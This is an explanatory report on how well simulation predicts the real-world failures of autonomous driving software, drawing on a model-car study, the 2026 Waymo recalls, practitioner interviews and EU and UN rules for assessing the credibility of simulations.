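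The easy course had its obstacles on straight sections. The hard course had one obstacle in a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a different room, with a busier background, another floor colour and narrower lane markings. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

| System and course | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
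| End-to-end, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5/5 (false alarm) | 5/5 (false alarm) | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0/3 (false confidence) | Not run | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Modular, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Modular, hard | 0/8 (false confidence) | 2/8 (partial false confidence) | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| Modular, new room | 0/3 | Not run | 0/3 | 0/3 |

For the end-to-end system, pure simulation both raised a false alarm and missed a real failure. A developer relying on it would have tried to fix the system's driving on the hard course, where the real car never failed, and would have had no warning about the new room, where the real car left the lane every time after covering about 37% of the course.

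The false alarms on the hard course probably came from the images. Lambertenghi and colleagues used one network throughout, trained only on real images, and their simulator was not fully photorealistic. Its images scored 0.21 to 0.23 for structural similarity to real ones, where identical images score 1. The network also failed all five vehicle-in-the-loop runs, in which a real car carried out its commands but it still received the same kind of simulated images. Retraining the network on simulated images, as the researchers did in the earlier model-car study, or translating the images to look more realistic might have prevented these failures.

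The simulation of the new room copied its track layout, floor and lane markings. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the simulation's unchanging visuals hid the differences that confused the network in the real room. The modular system, which did not use the camera, passed in every set-up in the new room.

The researchers also compared the cars' paths using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. For the end-to-end system on the hard course, the distance from the real path was 3.25 metres in simulation, 3.55 in vehicle-in-the-loop tests and 0.30 in mixed reality. These distances partly reflect the verdicts, because a car that leaves the track early ends up far from one that completes the lap. The modular system's result on the hard course is more informative, because it failed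 four times in both mixed reality and the real world, yet its paths still differed by 0.84 metres.

### Tracing the failures to perception

To find out why the modular system failed, Lambertenghi and colleagues repeated the hard course but gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles.

| Source of obstacle positions | Failures in simulation | Failures of the real car |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own lidar perception | 0/8 | 4/8 |
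| Exact positions | 0/8 | 0/8 |

With the lidar sensor and the clustering method bypassed, the real car's failures disappeared, and the distance between its path and the simulated one fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. Perception was therefore the likely cause, and the problem hadn't appeared in simulation because the simulated lidar data was clean. The researchers attribute the failures to the system detecting obstacles too late. Because the experiment bypassed the sensor and the clustering method together, it can't show how much each contributed.

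Perception may not be the whole explanation. The modular system also failed twice in the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, once at a different obstacle from the one involved in the real-world collisions. The lidar data in these tests were simulated, so real sensor noise can't have caused the failures. They may have come from the car's real motion, from delays or from chance.

To measure the actuation gap separately, the researchers sent the same commands to the real and the simulated car, and had both cars follow the same planned paths:

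| Measurement | Real car | Software-in-the-loop error | Vehicle-in-the-loop error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of left turns | 1.79 m | 0.81 m too small | None |
| Radius of right turns | 1.14 m | 0.16 m too small | None |
| Braking distance | 0.18 m | 0.02 m too short | 0.05 m too long |
| Path around sharp turns | – | 0.38 m off | 0.01 m off |

The real car turned less sharply to the left than to the right, and the simulator reproduced little of this asymmetry. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator was probably calibrated on right turns. Their results for straight driving are inconsistent, because they report that the simulated car went 0.87 metres farther than the real one in three seconds but was also slower on average.

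Braking error was larger in vehicle-in-the-loop testing than in pure simulation, an exception to the almost exact motion expected when a test uses the physical car. The cars approached the braking point at about 0.43 metres per second, so an extra delay of 0.12 seconds would account for the 5-centimetre discrepancy.

Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that the perception gap mattered more than the actuation gap. This fits their results, but the Donkey Car they tested was slow and light. Its simulated braking distance was about 12% too short, which is only 2 centimetres. A full-size car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so the same percentage error would be 1.7 metres and could easily change the conclusion.

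### How firm the mixed-reality result is

Most of these comparisons rest on very few runs. Fisher's exact test gives the following probabilities that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large:

| Comparison | Failures | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, hard course: simulation and real | 5/5 and 0/5 | 0.008 |
| Modular, hard course: simulation and real | 0/8 and 4/8 | 0.08 |
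| End-to-end, new room: simulation and real | 0/3 and 3/3 | 0.10 |
| Modular, hard course: vehicle-in-the-loop and real | 2/8 and 4/8 | 0.61 |

Only the false alarm on the hard course passes the usual threshold of 0.05. A comparison with three runs on each side could not have passed it, whatever the result. Both cases of false confidence point in the same direction, and the test with exact obstacle positions plausibly explains one of them, so they probably aren't both due to chance. But the increase from 0 to 2 to 4 failures in the modular system's tests is too weak to establish that vehicle-in-the-loop testing is more accurate than pure simulation.

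Mixed reality and the real world each produced four failures in eight runs, but each result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 16% and 84%. The researchers also repeated the real test until they had at least four successes, so the eighth real-world run was bound to be a success. Leaving it out gives four failures in seven runs. The crash positions are stronger evidence that the two set-ups agree, because the crashes happened at the same obstacle in both, although the cars left the lane in slightly different places.

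Mixed-reality images also resemble real ones partly because most of each picture comes from the real camera. In the tests with obstacles, their structural similarity to real images was 0.93. If a virtual obstacle fills a tenth of the picture and scores only 0.3 while the rest is identical, the average is still 0.93. A better check is how accurately the software placed the obstacles. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured this by drawing outlines around the real and virtual obstacles and dividing the area the outlines shared by the total area they covered. The result was 0.90 for a single obstacle 1.2 metres ahead. For two obstacles side by side, it was 0.42 at the same distance and 0.29 at 1.6 metres.

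The same caution applies to the verdicts. The end-to-end car probably failed in the new room because of how the room looked, and the mixed-reality tests used the real room. The three matching failures therefore show that inserting virtual obstacles did not change the result, but they do not show that a simulator can reproduce this kind of failure. The hard course tested the virtual obstacles more directly. The network, which had learned to steer around real obstacles, avoided the virtual ones in all five runs.

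Broadly, mixed reality gave the right result in all six combinations of system and course, while pure simulation was wrong in three. All six involved static obstacles, indoor light and a model car. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulator may have exaggerated the differences, but they expect similar problems, though of a different size, with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles. Only the end-to-end system used a neural network, so the results for the modular system are weak evidence about networks that detect objects in lidar data.

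### Full-size cars and missing verdicts

More recent paired tests with full-size cars mostly compare paths and distances, not failures. The Munich drives with a Volkswagen Passat, for example, included no real failures.

Luo and colleagues had a larger set of pairs, which included 75 drives along bends as well as the 138 through intersections. The correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9, both for the distance to the nearest vehicle and for how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. That is impressive, but it still leaves room for large errors on individual drives. If real distances have a standard deviation σ and the correlation is ρ, the typical error of the best straight-line prediction is

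σ · √(1 − ρ²).

At intersections, the published variances imply a standard deviation of about 12 metres, so a correlation of 0.995 gives a typical error of 1.2 metres. On bends, the standard deviation was about 10 metres and the correlation about 0.90, which gives a typical error of 4.4 metres. The errors may be smaller when another vehicle is close, but a correlation alone cannot show whether the simulator distinguishes a near miss from a collision. Developers also cannot assume that simulated and real results will correlate at all. Luo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 when they compared how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands in simulation and in reality.

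The 2026 mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies. Of these, 132 compare simulated and real results directly, but only 26 report collision rates, and only 8 report pass or fail results or how often a person had to take over. Researchers have put more effort into narrowing the gap between simulation and reality than into reporting these outcomes. 76% of the studies try to narrow it, often by making sensor data or traffic more realistic.

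To find out which differences matter, a study would have to trace an error from the sensor data through the car's behaviour to the test verdict. Few studies measure enough to try this. The mapping study includes 61 that cover more than one of its four areas of measurement, but only nine of these cover at least three areas, and only three cover all four. Even measuring all four does not establish that one difference caused another, and Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine from their data how many studies established such a link. They included only peer-reviewed work, so unpublished company tests may contain better evidence. Outsiders often cannot do the analysis because 80% of the studies released no code, data or other test material.

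The mapping study calls for shared sets of paired tests, with a complete table of matching and conflicting verdicts and with routine cases kept separate from borderline ones. Collecting these would take a lot of track time. By the 3/*n* rule, a team would have to rerun 60 tests that passed in simulation on the track, with no failures, to conclude that at most 5% of such passes are false. At GoMentum, where the tests covered one pedestrian at one junction, each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so 60 runs would take 10 to 15 hours. Eight people also spent half a day setting up the equipment before the first run.

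## Road failures, developers' practice and regulators' demands

Waymo says it has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation, and it recommends closed-loop simulation for finding rare events before its cars meet them on the road. In 2026 its driverless taxis still drove into floodwater and into closed motorway lanes, and the company recalled its whole fleet more than once. A recall in the United States is a formal notice of a safety defect, and for driving software it usually means an update or a limit on where the cars may go, not a visit to a garage.

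| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Set off again while a school bus was still flashing its red lights | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered motorway construction zones | Software update and operational changes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed motorway lanes | No driverless motorway trips for now |
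| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove on after losing sight of a police officer who had signalled stop | Software update |

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood washed it into a creek but injured no one (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026).

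The car had detected the hazard but responded badly. It would have passed a test that only required it to slow down in bad conditions, as some of the rules in *AutoMT* do. A simple simulator without realistic images of water could have exposed the fault by giving the planner the position of a flooded lane, as long as the test oracle required the car to stop.

Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. In May, the road-safety regulator NHTSA still listed the final remedy as missing in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The restrictions were evidently not enough, since later that month Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and further trouble with flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

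The construction-zone recall followed at least 13 events, which Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists by date. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first is a perception fault and the second a planning fault, so engineers might need different simulators to reproduce them.

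Waymo stopped driving on motorways, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to motorways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher among hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo's report contains no test results for the new software, and neither of these recall reports mentions simulation.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision. Waymo had already tightened its operating limits on 6 November, according to the Vietnamese news report *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* (Tiền Phong). California banned the company's driverless cars from its motorways on 11 November. The state's motor vehicle department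 said the latest incidents happened despite the corrections made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The 11 events in the autumn show that the June update left some failures in place. The update may still have had an effect, even though the spring had only 13 events, because the fleet had grown. A fair comparison would need the number of construction zones that the cars passed in each period.

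The second November recall involved a car that stopped correctly for a police officer's hand signal. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and once the way ahead was clear, the car set off and collided with another vehicle. A test on single images could easily miss this fault, because the car has to keep responding to the signal after the officer is out of view.

According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA is also examining whether Waymo's earlier school-bus update failed, since most of the reported violations happened after Waymo installed it.

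Other makers have had similar trouble. A Chinese commentary, DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), lists a 2025 recall of 270 driverless taxis from Amazon's Zoox because the software misjudged a vehicle's path. It also describes a recall by Cruise, a former competitor, of nearly 1,200 vehicles that braked hard without good reason, sometimes causing collisions and injuries. Cruise's fault would be easy to miss in a simulator whose virtual traffic always keeps a safe distance behind the tested car.

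### What a recall can prove about simulation

These recalls prove that some failures got past all of the developers' tests, or that the developers knew of them and had not fixed them. They do not prove that a simulator was inaccurate. For the San Antonio flood, at least four explanations are possible:

| Explanation | What would have happened before release | Where an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
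| Missing scenario | Nobody simulated a flooded fast road | The list of tests |
| Inaccurate simulation | The simulated car stopped where the real one drove on | A rerun of the event with the old software |
| Lenient oracle | The car only slowed down, and the test counted that as a pass | The pass and fail rules |
| Accepted risk | Engineers knew of the fault and released the software anyway | The release records |

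Rerunning the old software in a simulation of the flood is the most informative check of the simulator's validity. If the software drives into the simulated water, the simulator could have exposed the fault, and the tests or their rules were the reason it didn't. If the software stops, the simulation probably differs from the real event in some way. The investigator would have to use the simulator as it was before the flood, because engineers may since have adjusted it to match the event.

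Nor do the recalls reveal how many faults simulation catches. If *c* is the number of dangerous faults that developers found in simulation and *m* the number that only the road exposed, the detection rate is

*c* / (*c* + *m*).

When two faults are exposed on the road, simulation's catch rate is 50% if it caught two others and 99.8% if it caught 998. Waymo's recall reports include some of the faults that simulation missed (*m*) but none of those it caught (*c*). Even *m* is incomplete, because some missed faults have not yet caused an incident that anyone noticed.

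DoNews argues that the construction-zone recall should not count as a defect of world models, which is fair because nobody has published evidence linking the two. But floods and roadworks are familiar hazards, and Waymo can generate even unusual scenes with its own world model. Engineers may still not choose the right version of a scene to test. For example, a simulated lane closure with a complete row of cones is a different test from one with a gap wide enough to drive through.

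Fixing one failure can also cause new ones. DoNews describes work by researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan on a "seesaw effect", in which training makes a driving system safer in some scenarios and less safe in others. After fixing how a system handles construction zones, developers therefore need to rerun old tests as well as run new ones. For example, a car that has become more cautious around cones might stop abruptly beside a single cone on the hard shoulder.

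### The crash record beside the recalls

Despite the recalls, Waymo has a strong crash record. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than its human benchmark through June 2026, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about 58 expected crashes (55 / 0.95) and about three actual ones. If crashes occur independently, a count of three is compatible with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8. The reduction could therefore be from about 85% to 99%, before allowing for any error in the benchmark.

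Outside researchers have found a similar pattern in older data. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* describes a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Over 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, however, their crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

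This record is not enough to judge how safe the cars are near motorway construction. Waymo has based its human benchmarks on surface streets, not motorways. The closed-lane events also caused no collisions, so no crash rate would include them. A car with a low crash rate can still enter a construction zone at speed, where the outcome depends on whether a worker is in the lane.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes two critics with related concerns. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that combined statistics can play down edge cases and minor incidents. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, considers current data collection inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. The reduction in injuries is still large, but these objections are reasons to record near misses and rule violations too, especially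 since those events are common enough to compare with simulated results.

### How developers divide the work

Companies seldom publish how they combine simulation with physical tests. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Belgium. They had two to 12 years of experience in automated driving, and most worked for large firms. The researchers recruited seven through existing contacts. The sample is small and includes nobody based in the United States, so the study is a guide to common practices and problems but can't establish how widespread they are.

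Eight of the nine described a range of tests from pure software to complete vehicles. They use simulation for large numbers of scenarios and for dangerous or rare events. Hardware-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop tests reveal delays and hardware faults that software-only tests would miss. Proving grounds add real sensors under controlled conditions, and public roads add unscripted situations. Teams often go back to simulation after a physical test, for instance when the software changes.

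The interviewees judged a simulator by its purpose. A simulator good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, materials and reflections affect what the sensors record. To find out whether a network fails to detect a ramp closure sign at night, for example, the tester needs realistic models of the sign, the headlights and the camera.

Song and colleagues also describe differences between the network that developers train and the one that runs in the car. To fit a network on the car's computer, engineers may store its weights with fewer digits, remove some of its connections or train a smaller network to copy it. These changes can alter its outputs and response time. Results from simulating the original network may therefore not apply to the one in the car, so some teams repeat their simulated tests after the conversion.

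Deciding when to stop testing is harder. Interviewees mentioned pass rates, scenario coverage, mileage targets, comparisons with human drivers and their own engineering experience. Two said that limited time and equipment affect how much they can test, and such limits sometimes force teams to accept known weaknesses. "Accepted risk" is therefore a realistic explanation for some road failures, though the study does not connect it to Waymo's failures.

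### What regulators ask before a car drives

No US federal authority approves a driving system before a company puts it on the road. NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls, but California requires permits. Under the state's new rules, light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase and the manufacturer must submit a safety case, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

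Those miles are not enough evidence on their own. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without an injury would show only that the injury rate is probably below 6,000 per 100 million miles, about 78 times the human rate of 77. The manufacturer needs other evidence as well, and simulation is an obvious candidate.

The European Union requires approval before sale. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, applies to fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a defined area or along a fixed route, and to automated valet parking. Authorities review the safety concept, audit the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle. Manufacturers may submit simulation results as evidence, but they must show that the simulation tools are credible.

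The EU's approach closely follows a method developed at the United Nations, the New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving. It combines a catalogue of scenarios with five "pillars":

- Virtual tests cover large numbers of scenarios, including dangerous ones.
- Track tests repeat selected scenarios with a real vehicle.
- Road tests put the vehicle in ordinary traffic.
- Audits examine the design and the manufacturer's safety management.
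- Monitoring after release collects failures and feeds them back into the tests.

The pillars compensate for one another's weaknesses. A track test can reveal that the simulated brakes work better than the real ones, and simulation can cover thousands of variations that there is no time to test on a track. Only monitoring would catch a hazard nobody had thought of, but by then the cars are already carrying passengers.

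The UN method is guidance. To turn it into binding rules, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum, WP.29, scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a global regulation in two parallel versions, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as EU members and Japan, and one for a wider group that includes the United States and China. On that schedule, the first version would take effect around January 2027 at the earliest. Countries that vote for the second still have to write it into their own law.

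### A credibility assessment step by step

Under the EU and UN frameworks, a simulation is assessed on five properties: what it can do, how accurate it is, whether its software and data are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the purpose. In practice, much of the work is limiting the claim made for the simulation and then testing that claim against a real vehicle. The low-sun example, with invented numbers, can illustrate the procedure.

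The manufacturer first states the simulation's intended use, meaning the decision it will support. Here, the simulation should determine whether a car travelling at up to 50 km/h stops for a pedestrian who steps out at least 20 metres ahead, on a dry road with the sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon. The assessment also considers the harm that a wrong result could cause. A mistake mainly wastes time if engineers use the simulator only to choose track tests, but it could put a dangerous car on the road if simulated passes replace those tests, so the simulator then needs much stronger evidence.

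**Checking the software.** Next, the manufacturer checks that the program calculates what its designers intended. Suppose a simple simulator moves the car in steps of length Δ*t*, always using the speed at the start of the step. During braking it then overestimates the stopping distance by about

*v* · Δ*t* / 2.

At 50 km/h with steps of 0.05 seconds, the error is 35 centimetres. Halving the step halves the error. This check requires no real car, but it doesn't test whether the assumed braking force is right.

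**Validation against physical tests.** The manufacturer compares the simulation with a real vehicle, usually starting with separate parts such as the brakes and the camera and then testing the complete system. Suppose it runs 30 scenarios both in simulation and on a track with a dummy pedestrian, and measures how far from the pedestrian the car stops. The simulated car stops an average of 0.3 metres farther away than the real one, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres in the differences, so the simulator slightly overestimates the safety margin. These scenarios must be different from the ones engineers used to tune the simulator, or the agreement will look better than it is.

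**Error limits.** The manufacturer then decides how large an error the intended use can tolerate. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them are below

0.3 + 1.645 · 0.4 ≈ 1.0 metre.

A team could accept simulated passes in which the car stops more than a metre short of the pedestrian, and repeat closer cases on the track. A cautious team would add roughly 20 centimetres to that margin because 30 pairs give only an estimate of the spread.

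This margin works reasonably well for brakes and tyres, whose errors tend to vary gradually, but neural perception can fail abruptly. If glare affects the real camera for an extra 0.6 seconds, the car travels another 8.3 metres, so a 1-metre margin is useless. Even if thirty paired tests show no such failure, it could still occur in up to about 10% of cases. The manufacturer therefore needs a separate limit for missed or late detections, with enough paired tests to support it.

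Finally, the manufacturer defines the domain of validity, the conditions in which the evidence applies. Results from dry roads do not cover wet asphalt, and results with the sun 15 degrees above the horizon do not cover a sun at 3 degrees. The domain also depends on which conditions were tested together. If all the 50 km/h drives took place under a high sun and all the low-sun drives at 30 km/h, a simulated pass at 50 km/h under a low sun goes beyond the evidence.

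The domain can shrink when the car changes. A new camera needs a new sensor model. Retraining the driving network can also invalidate earlier comparisons, even if the simulator stays the same, because the new network may react to artificial details that the old one ignored. Repeating all 30 pairs after every update would be expensive, so manufacturers need a reasoned way to choose which to repeat.

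### What the rules leave to the manufacturer

The EU's credibility rules specify what a manufacturer must document, but they set no universal limit for error in a simulated image, lidar echo or stopping distance. The manufacturer proposes the measures, limits and comparisons with physical tests, and the authority decides whether they are convincing.

Some other requirements are numerical. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in if, among other conditions, the time to collision is greater than

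Δ*v* / (2 · 6) + 0.35 seconds

when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. For a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.18 seconds. This formula settles which crashes count as failures, a question that search-based tests often leave open. It does not settle how accurate the simulator must be. At that speed difference, placing the other vehicle 1 metre too far away changes the time to collision by 0.1 seconds, which can move a test across the limit.

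This freedom makes sense because a fixed limit on image error would be irrelevant to a planner that receives object positions and might be far too loose for a camera network. But two manufacturers can choose different measures and both report a validated simulator. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees observed that developers seldom share comparable results or test procedures, so outsiders can rarely compare the two. Regulators could reduce this problem without prescribing a simulator by requiring manufacturers to publish how many paired tests they ran and how often the verdicts disagreed.

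A credibility assessment also concerns the simulator more than the choice of tests. A manufacturer with excellent models of water, brakes and cameras could still never simulate a flooded road, or could simulate one and pass a car that slows down but drives into the water. Authorities have to look for such gaps in the scenario catalogue and the audit, and they face the same difficulty there as developers. The practitioners in Song and colleagues' study knew of no established method for deciding when a set of scenarios is complete enough.
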